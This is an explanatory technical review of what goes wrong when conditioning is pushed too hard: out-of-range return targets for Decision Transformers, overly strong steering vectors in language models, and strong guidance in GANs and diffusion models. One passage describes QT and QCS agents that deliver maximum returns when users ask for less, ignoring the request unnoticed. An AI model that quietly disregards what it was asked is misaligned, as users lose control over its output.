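Tanaka and colleagues put the reduction at 44.6% for the robots and 65.5% for Atari. (Their introduction gives 54.9% and 34.4%, which don't match their tables.) Most of the Atari improvement comes from Qbert, where the Decision Transformer's error varied enormously between runs. The fix is limited on the halfcheetah medium dataset because the returns there are bunched together, and a network can't learn what a label means from examples that nearly all carry the same one.

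### Getting the order right

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) also changes the training objective. Its method, Q-Align DT, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow an action. During training, the method randomly shifts the return labels up or down and compares the critic's estimates for the actions the agent predicts before and after the shift. A higher label should lead to an action with a higher estimate, and the method penalizes the agent if the estimate moves the wrong way. The penalty is zero when the order is right, so errors in the size of the critic's estimates do less harm.

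Yang and Zhang measured the typical gap between requested and achieved scores on nine robot datasets, using a scale on which an expert scores 100. The gap was 21.4 for the Decision Transformer, 18.6 for RADT and 9.0 for Q-Align DT.

RADT's advantage over the Decision Transformer is much smaller in Yang and Zhang's test than in its developers' own, and on halfcheetah medium-replay RADT did worse, with a gap of 50.2 against the Decision Transformer's 30.9. The range of requested returns may explain the difference. Tanaka and colleagues, who developed RADT, stayed within the returns each dataset contained, while Yang and Zhang swept each robot's full range of benchmark returns, which for the weaker datasets probably includes returns above any recorded. A network that can't ignore the requested return may do worse on those requests, as DT-Concat did. But RADT still had smaller gaps than the Decision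 Transformer on most of the nine datasets, so it isn't at a general disadvantage.

Two other methods in the comparison, QT and QCS, use a critic to push the agent towards the most valuable action. They score well when the user wants the maximum, but they also tend to score well when the user asks for less, ignoring the request in a way few users would notice. Their tracking gaps were 34.2 and 32.8, respectively.

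Q-Align DT avoided this trade-off on the benchmark. When asked for high returns, it averaged 95.2 across the nine datasets, against 76.2 for the Decision Transformer. Yang and Zhang also prove that, as the requested return grows without limit, Q-Align DT's behaviour approaches always choosing the action that the critic rates highest, so an impossibly high request would have the same effect as asking for the best return it can achieve. However, the proof assumes that the recordings cover every possible action, and the behaviour will only be good if the critic's ratings are right.

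### What the recordings can support

Better networks can't remove every limit, since some of them lie in the data. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, asked what such an agent would do with unlimited data and a perfect fit. They prove that, on average,

requested return − achieved return ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

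for an episode of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Here α is the probability that the recorded behaviour earns exactly the requested return, and ε is the chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result. In a fully predictable world ε is zero, so the agent achieves any return that the recorded behaviour sometimes achieves. For a return that it never achieves, α is zero and the guarantee disappears.

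The bound is useful for showing which conditions matter, but it is too loose to predict real scores. With 100 steps, ε at 0.001 and α at 0.1, it allows a shortfall of 120, even though the largest possible return is 100.

One reason is coverage, because a dataset may have to be very large to include the requested outcome. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a predictable world with four states and episodes of H steps, in which only a request for a return above H/2 leads to the better first action. The recorded behaviour earns such a return less than once in 10^(H/2) episodes, or less than once in ten billion when H is 20. Methods that learn from single steps and use them to work out the value of a whole path don't need such an episode in the data.

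The other condition is that returns don't depend on luck. Suppose one action always returns 0.9, while another returns 1 with a probability of 10% and otherwise 0. Every recorded episode with a return of 1 contains the second action, so an agent asked for 1 will always choose it and get 0.1 on average. The network correctly predicts which action goes with a return of 1, but the user wanted to know which action to take.

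Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives a more favourable account of the same idea. He studies agents that imitate the actions found in successful episodes. If Q(a) is the success rate after action a and V is the average success rate in that state, imitation changes the probability of the action from π₀(a) to

π₊(a) = π₀(a) · Q(a) / V

Imitating only the successful attempts makes actions that succeed more often than average more likely. Russo proves that this is the best first-order improvement available within a limited distance of the recorded behaviour, and that it can't lower the success rate. The distance depends on how much the choice of action affects success, so behaviour barely changes when the choice matters little. For example, if two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and each is chosen half the time, imitation raises the success rate from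 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain.

Russo's guarantee is consistent with the collapse of RvS because it covers only exact imitation of outcomes that the recorded behaviour sometimes reaches. When the requested return is higher than any in the data, there are no successful episodes to imitate, so the output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

The guarantee also weakens when "success" means a return above some threshold. In Russo's example, one of 100 actions returns 0.9 on average, with little variation. The other 99 return 0.5 on average but often land near 0 or 1. At a threshold of 0.8, the good action succeeds about 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%, so imitation roughly triples the good action's share, from 1% to 3%. At 0.99, a level that does occur in the data, the good action succeeds only 1.5% of the time and the volatile one 6.4%,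 so imitation favours the volatile actions and the agent gets worse.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, suggest that an agent can beat its best recorded return without an out-of-range request by replacing the single request at the start with a new one at every step. Suppose one recorded episode earns 10 and then 2, another earns 3 and then 9, and both pass through the same state in the middle. The best recorded return is 12. An agent asked for 12 earns 10, which lowers its remaining request to 2, so it repeats the weak ending. Their method instead requests 9, the highest return that any episode earned from the middle state onwards. The agent then earns 19 in total, and every request was for a return in the data.

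Chen and colleagues had done something similar in a small 2021 demonstration with a network trained only on random walks through a graph. The network found the shortest paths when given the largest possible return at each point as its target. This approach can still fail, because the highest recorded return may come from a lucky gamble. In the example with the payoff of 0.9, the agent would still request 1 and choose the worse action.

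## What happens to a language model when a steering vector is made too strong?

A steering vector is added directly to the activations that carry the prompt, so the stronger the vector, the smaller the prompt's share of those activations. A language model therefore can't ignore the vector the way a Decision Transformer can ignore an impossible target return, which it receives as a separate token.

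A steering vector v is the difference between a model's average activations on texts that show a trait and on texts that don't. Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. To make a vector for a trait such as joy, Taimeskhanov and colleagues had a language model write 500 joyful texts. For comparison, they used either 500 texts that express the opposite or 500 texts that the model being steered wrote from an empty prompt. Subtracting the averages largely cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as being in English.

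Taimeskhanov and colleagues add the steering vector v at every position of the input, so it changes the model's representation of the prompt as well as the state used to predict the next token. Ten texts of each kind were enough to reproduce the main effects.

### Most tokens rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov and colleagues first study the effect of α in a simplified model with no layers. Each context has a vector h that training can set freely, and a matrix W turns h into one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. They assume that every token belongs to exactly one concept, that each context contains tokens from only one concept, and that the trained model reproduces the data's probabilities perfectly. These assumptions allow an exact answer, though real language breaks all of them.

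Steering adds α·Wv to the logits. A logit is the logarithm of a probability, up to a constant. For each token z, Wv is therefore the average log probability of z after joyful contexts minus its average log probability after the comparison contexts. Calling this difference M(z), the steered probability is

p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / (the sum of the same expression over all tokens)

A token with M = 2 is about 7.4 times as likely after joyful contexts as after the others, and each unit of α multiplies its weight by 7.4 again. Here is an invented vocabulary of four tokens, in which the first two belong to the target concept:

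| Token | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| joyful | 3 | 1% | 12% | 44% | 71% | 95% |
| happy | 2 | 8% | 37% | 48% | 28% | 5% |
| table | 0 | 76% | 47% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| gloom | −1 | 15% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| joyful and happy together | | 9% | 49% | 92% | 99% | 100% |

"Happy" fits the concept, but its probability rises only to about 50% and then falls, because the probabilities of all tokens must sum to 1. The slope of a token's probability is p_α(z) · (M(z) − M̄), where M̄ is the average of M under the current distribution. Steering keeps raising M̄ because it moves probability to tokens with a high M. In the table, M̄ starts at 0.04 and passes 2, the value of M for "happy", at about α = 1.7. Beyond that point, "happy" loses probability to "joyful".

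Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α increases, the probability of every token except those with the highest or lowest M rises to a single peak and then falls. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a smaller α than tokens inside it. This suggests a useful middle range of α, where unrelated tokens have become unlikely but several words for the concept are still likely.

The bottom row of the table follows a sigmoid, a curve that starts slowly, steepens and then levels off. If F is the total probability of the target concept, then

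dF/dα = F · (1 − F) · (average M inside the concept − average M outside it)

The slope is small when F is near 0 or near 1. In this simplified model, saturation occurs only because a probability can't exceed 100%. Most other concepts lose all their probability as α grows. (One sentence in the paper has them returning to their unsteered value, but the formula beside it and the proof both give zero.)

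### What steering costs

The loss on ordinary text also has a simple form near α = 0. The increase is approximately

½ · α² · (the variance of M, averaged over contexts)

A perfectly trained model is already at its lowest loss, so the formula has no linear term in α, and a small step in either direction raises the loss very little. In the four-token example, the loss rises by about 0.003 at α = 0.1 and by about 0.012 at α = 0.2, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the increase.

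Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always degrades overall performance. Steering does always increase the loss, but the loss measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, most of which isn't joyful. When a user steers the model toward joy, some of the increase is the effect they asked for. A higher loss therefore doesn't show that a gently steered answer is worse than an unsteered one.

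The simplified model stops being realistic when α is far from zero. Its loss keeps growing linearly, by about 3 per unit of α in the example, while a real language model's loss levels off.

### Why the prompt drops out

Real Transformers level off because they normalise their activations. Before each step inside a block, and again before computing the logits, the model rescales the activation to a standard size. A common version is

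LN(x) = √d · x / |x|

where d is the number of coordinates and |x| is the length of x. (The model also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor.) Only the direction of x affects the result, so LN(x) and LN(10x) are equal.

Suppose the steering vector enters at some middle layer. Each later block computes an update and adds it to the running activation, so αv is still present at the end:

final activation = h + αv + R(α)

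Here R(α) is the sum of all the later updates. Every block computes its update from a normalised input, whose size doesn't grow with α, so each update has a maximum size, and so does their sum. The state h doesn't change with α either. As α grows, αv therefore outgrows the other two terms, and the direction of the total approaches the direction of v:

logits = LN(h + αv + R(α)) Wᵀ → LN(v) Wᵀ

The main result that Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove for real architectures is that, as the steering strength α grows, the model's output distribution approaches a limit that doesn't depend on the prompt. Near that limit, the output saturates, so raising α further no longer changes it. Changing the prompt doesn't change it either, so the model no longer follows its instructions. The loss also levels off, because a fixed distribution has a fixed loss.

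The prompt also loses its influence inside the later layers. Steering at every position changes each prompt token's hidden state from hᵢ to hᵢ + αv. When α is large, these states all point in nearly the same direction after normalisation, so attention can barely distinguish one token from another. Steering only the last position leaves the rest of the prompt intact, but the limit for the next token is the same, because what attention retrieves from the other positions is part of the bounded term R(α).

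The prompt's influence fades gradually as the steering strength α increases. Its share of the final activation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/α, so doubling an already large α roughly halves that share.

The limit describes the model's behavior at very large steering strengths. At moderate strengths, R(α) can change in complicated ways as the later layers process states unlike any that occurred in training. The theorem sets a maximum size for R(α) but doesn't predict its content, so users can't use it to find the α at which the text will start to fail.

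### An example with two prompts

A small example with two dimensions and three tokens illustrates the calculation. Suppose prompt A produces the state (1, 0) and prompt B the state (0, 1). The rows of W for the three tokens are (5, 0), (0, 5) and (3, 4). The steering vector v = (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as the third token's row, so the third token represents the target concept. Normalisation scales each state to length 1, and there are no later layers.

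Without steering, prompt A gives the logits 5, 0 and 3. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.88, 0.01 and 0.12, with an entropy of 0.58 bits. At α = 5, the state becomes (1, 0) + 5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (4, 4). Scaling this to unit length gives (0.71, 0.71) and logits of about 3.5, 3.5 and 4.9.

| α | Prompt A: tokens 1, 2, 3 | Entropy (bits) | Prompt B: tokens 1, 2, 3 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
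| 0 | 0.88, 0.01, 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.00, 0.73, 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.47, 0.05, 0.47 | 1.24 | 0.02, 0.49, 0.49 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.16, 0.16, 0.67 | 1.24 | 0.06, 0.32, 0.63 | 1.18 |
| 20 | 0.11, 0.22, 0.67 | 1.21 | 0.08, 0.26, 0.66 | 1.20 |
| limit | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 1.20 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 1.20 |

As the steering vector gets stronger, the two prompts' token distributions become identical, even though their most likely tokens differed at the start. The target token's probability levels off at 67%, which shows that a response curve can flatten while the probability of the concept is still well below 100%.

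Entropy rises for both prompts, so the distribution spreads out instead of collapsing onto one token. With v = (1, 0), however, the limiting logits are 5, 0 and 3, and both prompts end at 0.58 bits. Prompt A's entropy doesn't change, because its state already points along v, while prompt B's rises from 0.88 bits to about 1.28 at α = 1.5 and then falls. Under the theorem, the vector determines the final entropy, which need not be low.

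Without normalisation, the entropy would nearly always fall close to zero. If prompt A keeps its full logits at α = 5, they are 20, 20 and 28, so the third token has a probability above 99.9% and the entropy is about 0.01 bits. The simplified model behaves this way because nothing limits the gap between the top logit and the others. A real model's final distribution can still be narrow if v strongly favours a few rows of W, but only a measurement can establish that.

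### Eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, ranging from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters, which they trained themselves, to a Qwen 3 model with 8 billion. The others were two smaller Qwen 3 models and models from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families. They steered the models towards twelve concepts, including joy, depression, lying, maths and coding.

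Of the eight most likely next tokens at a steering strength of α = 200, most had risen in probability and then fallen as α increased from 0, while a few kept rising and came to dominate. When steering was applied at a middle or late layer, the dominant tokens were usually words related to the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, or "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for maths. At early layers, they were less often related to the concept.

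These results suggest that the limiting distribution is often narrow. But the plots cover only eight tokens from a large vocabulary, and the researchers picked them because they were likely at the end, so the plots don't show how a typical token behaves. The simplified model also predicts that the tokens with the highest M should become the most likely. This held only for steering at the last layer, where almost no computation separates the steered state from the logits.

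Taimeskhanov and colleagues generated 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and had a second language model judge whether the concept appeared. They report that the curves of concept presence against strength had the predicted sigmoid shape more often than not, but were messier for harder concepts such as lying and for early layers.

When researchers steered a small Gemma model towards evil, the concept score rose at low strengths, dipped and then rose again. The first peak was mostly an error by the judge, which had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge examples of words that should not count removed most of that peak. The standard instruction also accepted a single related word as enough, even in a sentence that made no sense. A score that rises to its maximum and stays there could therefore come from a model that writes only broken text.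 At some strengths, punctuation became the most likely token, which lowered the concept score and ruined the output.

The loss on a million tokens of web text was lowest near a steering strength (α) of zero, rose in both directions, and levelled off at large strengths, as predicted. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, fell as the strength of the evil vector increased.

### From coherent to broken

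Loss and concept scores are weak measures of whether a reply makes sense. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured coherence in Qwen3.5-27B at several steering strengths. They made the vector by subtracting the original model's average activations from those of a version fine-tuned on insecure code, using the same prompts for both. They added it at the first 16 of the model's 64 layers. A second language model scored each of 313 replies from 0 to 100 for whether it made sense as an answer to its prompt, and replies scoring above 50 passed.

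| Steering strength | Replies that passed | Share | Average coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 | 100% | 94.05 |
| 3 | 63 of 313 | 20.13% | 26.43 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 | 1.28% | 4.30 |

Replies go from fully coherent to mostly broken between strengths 1 and 3. For one prompt, the reply at strength 3 began with the same formatting marker four times in a row. At strength 5, the reply began with a line break and markers that normally signal the end of a text. Cao and colleagues warn against counting such replies as refusals. Experimenters who count only how often an unwanted behaviour appears would see it fall at high strengths and might conclude that the model had become safe again, when it could no longer answer.

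The strengths 1, 3 and 5 are meaningful only in this setup. Cao and colleagues also tested a vector from a version fine-tuned on secure code, which they added at four middle layers. At strength 3, all 313 replies passed. Both the direction and the layers had changed, so either could explain the difference. Adding vectors at 16 layers also means the changes can build up more, because each layer adds to a state that earlier layers have already shifted.

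### Fluent answers that lose the task

A steered model's reply can stay readable but no longer address part of the prompt. Relevance scores fell under steering in studies by Bas and Novak and by Yang and colleagues, and individual replies show how this happens.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave Llama-3.1-8B two conflicting instructions, one from the developer (in the system prompt) and one from the user. The instructions conflicted over form, such as present or past tense, or bulleted or numbered lists. The model usually obeyed the user. To make it obey the developer, the researchers trained four simple classifiers, one for each type of conflict, to predict from the activations which instruction the model would follow. They used the average of the four classifiers' directions as a steering vector at layer 12.

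The model followed the developer in 13.2% of its readable replies at strength 0, 39.5% at strength 5, and a peak of 53.0% at strength 7. The rate then levelled off, and repetition became severe at strength 10. The effect varied widely between prompts. At the peak, six of the eight combinations of conflict and direction were above 65%, while the other two remained near zero.

In one trial, the developer asked for the present tense, the user asked for the past tense, and the question was how to save money on a tight budget. The unsteered model gave ordinary advice in the past tense. With the steering vector at strength 5, the output was still grammatical and about money, but it no longer gave advice. It began "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money" and went on to list things that the reader would not be able to do, such as cooking meals from scratch or going on holiday.

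The reply isn't in the present tense either, but the program that checked the tense counted it as a success. The program looked mainly for past-tense verbs and treated their absence as the present tense, so it accepted the future tense. Steering had moved the model away from the past tense, but the reply still didn't follow the instruction. The same program scored the other tense trials, so those success rates may be somewhat too high.

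The control score was misleading for another vector, which came from a single classifier for all four conflicts. At one setting, 27.6% of the replies counted as following the developer, about twice the unsteered rate, but 98.3% of all replies were repetition loops. Since only 1.7% of replies were not loops, more than nine in ten of the apparent successes must have been loops.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore exclude broken replies, including loops, and report compliance among the rest. A steering strength that ruins most replies could still score well if the few readable ones comply, so the score should be reported alongside the share of replies that are readable.

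Grammar is a cleaner test, because changing a sentence's tense shouldn't change its topic. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards particular tenses and aspects (aspect is the difference between "she drives" and "she is driving"). When the prompt asked only for a sentence, the best settings produced the intended tense without degenerate output in 94% of cases for Llama and 96% for Qwen.

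The subject often changed as well. Given three slightly different requests for a sentence, the unsteered Llama model wrote about a sunset, a sunny sky and a company policy. When it was steered towards the present tense, all three sentences began "I am a 25-year-old". The sentences are fluent, but they look like an early form of what the theorem predicts, because different prompts led to nearly the same output. However, the prompts did not specify a subject, so steering had little to override.

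In another task, the prompt gave examples of sentences followed by exact copies, and the model had to copy the next one. Given "He has thought about this", Llama under past-tense steering wrote "He had not thought about anything else". The tense moved into the past as intended, but the meaning also changed. None of the four main measures that Klerings and colleagues used would record this as a failure, because they cover grammar and degeneration but not meaning. A separate measure of similarity between steered and unsteered text averaged 0.56 for sentences the model wrote freely and 0.69 for the copies. Steering evidently changed the content less when the prompt specified it.

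This extra resistance also weakened the control. When the examples in the prompt conflicted with the steering, the success rate was at most 73%, and it fell as low as 18% for aspect. A stronger vector can overcome a conflicting prompt, but a vector strong enough to change the tense may also change the topic.

### How strong is too strong?

The limit on α varies between models. Klerings and colleagues scaled their vectors to length 1 and found that strengths of 5 to 25 worked best for Llama, while Qwen needed 100 to 250. They suggest this is because Qwen's activations are generally larger. In both models, the activations grow from layer to layer, and the best strength tended to grow with them.

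The normalisation formula supports this explanation, because the direction of h + αv depends on the length of αv relative to the length of h. In the example with two prompts, if the states were ten times as long, α would have to be ten times as large to produce the same probabilities. The two sets of results for Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with this. Both used vectors of length 1, and they agree reasonably well, since Balp-Straffon and colleagues found their peak at 7, inside the range of 5 to 25. Cao and colleagues didn't rescale their vectors to length 1, so their values of 1 to 5 are on a different scale.

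Anthropic has published a usable steering range for one of its own models. Its researchers used feature steering, which gets its directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of features. They steered the model by changing the strength of one feature. They report a "sweet spot" for steering factors between −5 and 5, within which the model's capabilities didn't change significantly. The features concerned social bias, and the sample outputs in the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) include one for awareness of gender bias.

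The steering factor isn't the α of an added vector, so a factor of 5 can't be compared with a strength of 5 in the other experiments. The range also concerns general capabilities, so a model could keep its exam scores at a factor of 4 and still drift from what the user asked, as the Llama model did when its text stayed grammatical but went off topic. Anthropic described its findings as preliminary and mixed.

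Even for one model and one vector, the limit varies between prompts. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the strength at which a token peaks depends on the context, which supports methods that adapt the strength to each prompt. Where the vector is added also matters. Klerings and colleagues had Llama repeat the sentence "It is snowing" while steering it towards the past. The model wrote "It was snowing" when they added the vector just before the verb, but "It was a day" when they kept adding it throughout the sentence.

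## Why does strong guidance make images saturate and lose variety?

Steering also works on image generators. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code z, into an image, so adding a vector to the code changes the image. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "Steerability" of Generative Adversarial Networks*, searched for vectors that zoom, shift or recolour a picture. They edited a GAN's own images with ordinary image operations, then adjusted a vector v until the image from z + αv came close to the edited one. They mainly used BigGAN, trained on photographs from 1,000 categories.

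The vectors worked over a limited range. The main object in BigGAN's images is usually in the middle, at 0.5 of the width and height, and shifting could move its most common position only within the range 0.3 to 0.7. Jahanian and colleagues measured image quality with FID, a standard distance between generated and real images (lower is better). FID rose sharply for vertical shifts beyond 150 pixels. For zoom, it started to rise past a factor of 8 in either direction. The vector had been fitted on zooms of up to 4, so it could go somewhat beyond its training range before quality began to drop, although each further step had less effect.

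Zooming in on a Persian cat enlarged it only up to a certain size, an effect called saturation. Zooming out shrank the cat only to a certain point, and the image also became unrealistic. Images from the same category also became less varied as α grew.

### What the photographs allow

The same vector could turn a red sports car blue but had little effect on a fire engine. Sports cars come in many colours, while nearly all the fire engines in the training photographs are red. Jahanian and colleagues tested this link between variety and steering on 100 categories by comparing how much a property varied in the photographs with how far steering could move it. Steering could zoom laptops, which people photograph at many sizes, further than robins.

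The correlation was between 0.28 and 0.59 for straight walks, depending on the property, and between 0.49 and 0.60 for curved walks, in which a small network chooses each step. Variation in the data therefore accounts for about 8% to 36% of the differences between categories, leaving most of them unexplained. An experiment that changed the training data provides better evidence. The researchers trained a small GAN on handwritten digits, with and without shifted, zoomed and rotated copies. The digits kept their shape under stronger steering when training had included the copies. But the same approach failed on a harder set of small colour photographs. A different GAN, StyleGAN, could produce green faces although its training photographs had none, so the data don't set a strict limit.

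Some of the degradation comes from the latent code. Training draws z from a Gaussian distribution, and adding a long vector gives a code that this distribution would almost never produce. Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli (2020), in *GAN "Steerability" without Optimization*, avoid this by keeping the code at its original length and only turning it towards v. After five steps, their curved paths gave a better FID than straight ones but changed the image slightly less. They also found that the earlier curved walks of Jahanian and colleagues ended at the same unnatural image for every starting point in a category, much as strong steering makes a language model produce the same output whatever the prompt.

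### Two predictions and the gap between them

In diffusion models, the guidance scale w belongs to a method called classifier-free guidance. During training, the developer removes the caption or class label from a small share of the examples, so the network learns to denoise with and without it. The sampler then combines the two predictions:

guided prediction = unconditional + w · (conditional − unconditional)

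When the guidance scale w is 1, the guided prediction equals the ordinary conditional prediction. A larger w moves it further along the line from the unconditional prediction through the conditional one, beyond both of the network's predictions.

A little guidance helps a great deal. For DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives an FID of 9.62 without guidance and 2.27 at w = 1.5. *CADS* (Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a much worse FID of 20.83 for the same model at w = 5. The tests may have differed in other settings, but precision and recall suggest that the images stayed convincing while covering much less of what real photographs show. Between w = 1.5 and w = 5, precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, rose from 0.83 to 0.92. Recall, the share of real images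 that resemble something the model generates, fell from 0.57 to 0.32.

### A case with an exact answer

The usual explanation is that guidance draws images from a sharpened density, proportional to

p(x|c)^w · p(x)^(1−w)

Suppose an image is a single number x, with p(x) = N(0, 1) for all images and p(x|c) = N(μ, 0.5) for those that fit the caption. The second number in each bracket is the variance. The logarithm of the sharpened density is then, up to a constant,

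−w(x − μ)² − (1 − w)x²/2 = −½(w + 1)x² + 2wμx

This is another Gaussian, with mean 2wμ/(w + 1) and variance 1/(w + 1). The first four columns below describe it, and the last two give the variance that actual samplers produce.

| w | Mean | Variance | Entropy (bits) | Variance, random sampler | Variance, deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00μ | 0.500 | 1.55 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
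| 3 | 1.50μ | 0.250 | 1.05 | 0.194 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 1.75μ | 0.125 | 0.55 | 0.077 | 0.008 |
| 15 | 1.88μ | 0.063 | 0.05 | 0.034 | 0.00003 |

The mean levels off at 2μ, but the entropy keeps falling by half a bit each time the variance halves. (The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, so only the differences matter.) Raising w from 1 to 3 moves the mean by 0.5μ. Raising it from 7 to 15 lowers the entropy by the same amount but moves the mean by only 0.125μ. At high guidance scales, the same loss of variety therefore brings a smaller and smaller gain in the requested property.

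The mean stops at 2μ because the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) is largest there. An image at 2μ is the strongest evidence for the caption, even though images that fit the caption are most common at μ. As w grows, the ratio dominates the density, and the samples concentrate around 2μ.

The narrowing also depends on the two variances. If p(x|c) were as wide as p(x), with a variance of 1, the sharpened density would have mean wμ and variance 1, so the property would keep growing with w but the samples wouldn't narrow. In this example, guidance reduces variety only because the caption already narrows the range of images.

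### What guided samplers draw

Real guided sampling doesn't draw exactly from the sharpened density. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, proved this with the same Gaussian example, except that μ was zero and both variances were twice as large. After halving their results to match the table, the deterministic sampler, which adds no new noise after the start, gives a variance of 2^(−w). The random sampler, which adds fresh noise at each step, gives (1 − 2^(1−2w))/(2w − 1). Both are narrower than the sharpened density for any w above 1. (Their text describes the random sampler's variance as about twice that of the density for large w, but their formulas give about half.)

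The mismatch arises because the sampler sharpens the noisy versions of p(x|c) and p(x) at each noise level. As *What does guidance do?* (2024) also notes, this is different from sharpening the clean densities and then adding noise. Bradley and Nakkiran show that random guided sampling is equivalent to alternating ordinary denoising with small steps towards a sharpened density whose exponent is 2w − 1 instead of w. In the Gaussian example, a sharpened density with that exponent has a variance of 1/(2w), or 0.071 at w = 7, close to the sampler's 0.077.

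In *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, Jiang and Ma (2026) derive an exact correction for the deterministic sampler. The correction multiplies the sharpened density by a factor that shrinks as the conditional and unconditional predictions disagree more along the path to an image. In the Gaussian example, the final predictions agree at 2μ and disagree more with distance from it, so the correction narrows the distribution further.

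The mean also changes with w. Solving the deterministic sampler's equation for the example gives a mean of 2μ at w = 3 and 2.4μ at w = 7, and at larger w the mean falls back towards 2μ. The sharpened density is therefore a fair guide to the direction of the effect but underestimates its size.

Real captions allow several kinds of image, which a single Gaussian can't represent. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues solve a case in which the captioned images form several clusters around a common centre, while the unconditional model represents all images as one Gaussian as wide as a single cluster. Guidance then moves each cluster w times as far from the centre, which exaggerates its features. It also gives extra weight to images near the one the sampler would produce from a starting noise of zero.

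In this model, the clusters keep moving outwards as w grows, as they do in the equal-variance example above, so the levelling at 2μ doesn't hold in general. The loss of variety is milder because there is a limit on how far the samples can concentrate, which Pfrommer and colleagues prove. They report both effects in large pretrained image models, with only a limited collapse towards the zero-noise image.

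### When guidance adds detail

Guidance can prevent a different kind of failure in image generators that, like language models, predict one token after another. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, tested three such models by always choosing the most likely next token. Without guidance, the models mostly repeated earlier tokens and produced images of nearly a single colour.

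Photographs contain many plain patches, such as sky or wall, so repeating the last token is often a good prediction with or without the caption. Guidance amplifies the difference between these two predictions, so it doesn't boost a token that both favor equally. Suppose "repeat" has a logit of 5 in both, while a textured token has 4 with the caption and 2 without it. Without guidance, the model favors "repeat". At w = 2, "repeat" stays at 5 and the textured token rises to 2 + 2 · (4 − 2) = 6, so the model favors the textured token.

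Too much guidance leads to the opposite failure, excessively complex textures. Zhou and colleagues found this when they generated images from only the difference between the predictions, which is the limit of very large w. Their result is consistent with the loss of variety in diffusion models because they measured complexity within each image, and a model could produce the same complex image every time.

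### Colours outside the valid range

Strong guidance also produces garish, washed-out or overly bright images. This colour saturation is unrelated to the flattening of a response curve. It is also separate from the loss of variety, since the images in a very varied set can all be too bright.

Imagen's developers found that strong guidance saturates images because it pushes intermediate predictions outside the valid pixel range of −1 to 1. Suppose the unconditional prediction for three pixels is 0.4 each and the conditional prediction is 0.64, 0.56 and 0.40, all within range. At a guidance weight of w = 5, the guided prediction is 1.6, 1.2 and 0.4, so the first two pixels are out of range. Such errors can build up from step to step.

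Thresholding brings pixel values back into the range from -1 to 1. The simplest version clips any value outside that range, so pixels of 1.6, 1.2 and 0.4 become 1, 1 and 0.4, and the difference between the first two is lost. Imagen's dynamic thresholding instead computes a high percentile of the absolute pixel values at each step. If that percentile is above 1, the method clips values beyond it and then divides every pixel by it. With a percentile of 1.6, the same pixels become 1, 0.75 and 0.25, so the first two remain distinct. Neither version restores variety, because both act on each image separately. Thresholding also doesn't apply directly to models such as Stable Diffusion, which denoise a compressed version of the image that has no fixed range of values.

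Adaptive projected guidance (APG) changes the guidance term by separating the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions into two parts, one parallel to the conditional prediction and one perpendicular to it. It then reduces or removes the parallel part, which mainly makes existing values larger and so raises the contrast. In the three-pixel example, removing this part gives about 0.90, 0.58 and −0.04, all within the valid range. The full method also limits the size of the guidance term and uses information from earlier steps.

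Jiang and Ma vary w during sampling instead. They calculate that a constant w gives far too much weight to the early, noisy steps, so their schedule reduces guidance there. It also reduces guidance near the end, when errors in the predictions matter more. They report less colour saturation and a better balance between variety and quality on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL.

### Getting variety back

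CADS, the method of Sadat and colleagues, blurs the condition at the start of sampling. It replaces the vector y that represents the caption or label with

√γ · y + s · √(1 − γ) · n

where n is random noise and s sets its strength. The value of γ goes from 0 to 1 as sampling proceeds, so the model at first receives only noise and later the true condition. Different starting points can then develop into different images before the condition takes hold. The program usually also rescales the noisy vector to its original mean and spread, because the sampler can otherwise go wrong when the noise is strong.

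Sadat and colleagues compared ordinary sampling with CADS at the same high guidance scale:

| Model or data | w | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 256 pixels | 5 | 20.83 → 9.47 | 0.92 → 0.82 | 0.32 → 0.62 |
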